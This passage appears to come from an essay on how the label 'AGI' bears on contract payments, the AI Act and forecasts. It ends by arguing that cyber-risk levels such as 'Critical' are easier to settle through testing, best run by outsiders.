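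| Whether a payment that depends on AGI is due | No | What the contract means by AGI, and who decides |
| Whether the AI Act covers a program | No | Whether the program meets the Act's definition |
| Whether to believe that AGI will arrive by 2030 | Only once the forecaster has explained it | What the forecaster expects machines to do by then |

The same person may have to make both kinds of decision about one machine. A safety officer deciding who may use Astra's hacking abilities could rightly ignore Brockman's remark. But under the October 2025 terms, a lawyer at the same company would have had to ask whether the remark amounted to a declaration of AGI.

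A risk level such as "Critical" is also a label, and a company that would lose customers if its model reached that level has a reason to argue that the model falls just short. That argument should be easier to settle than one about intelligence, because testers can check whether the model broke into a well-defended system and how much help it had. It would be easier still if someone outside the company ran the tests.
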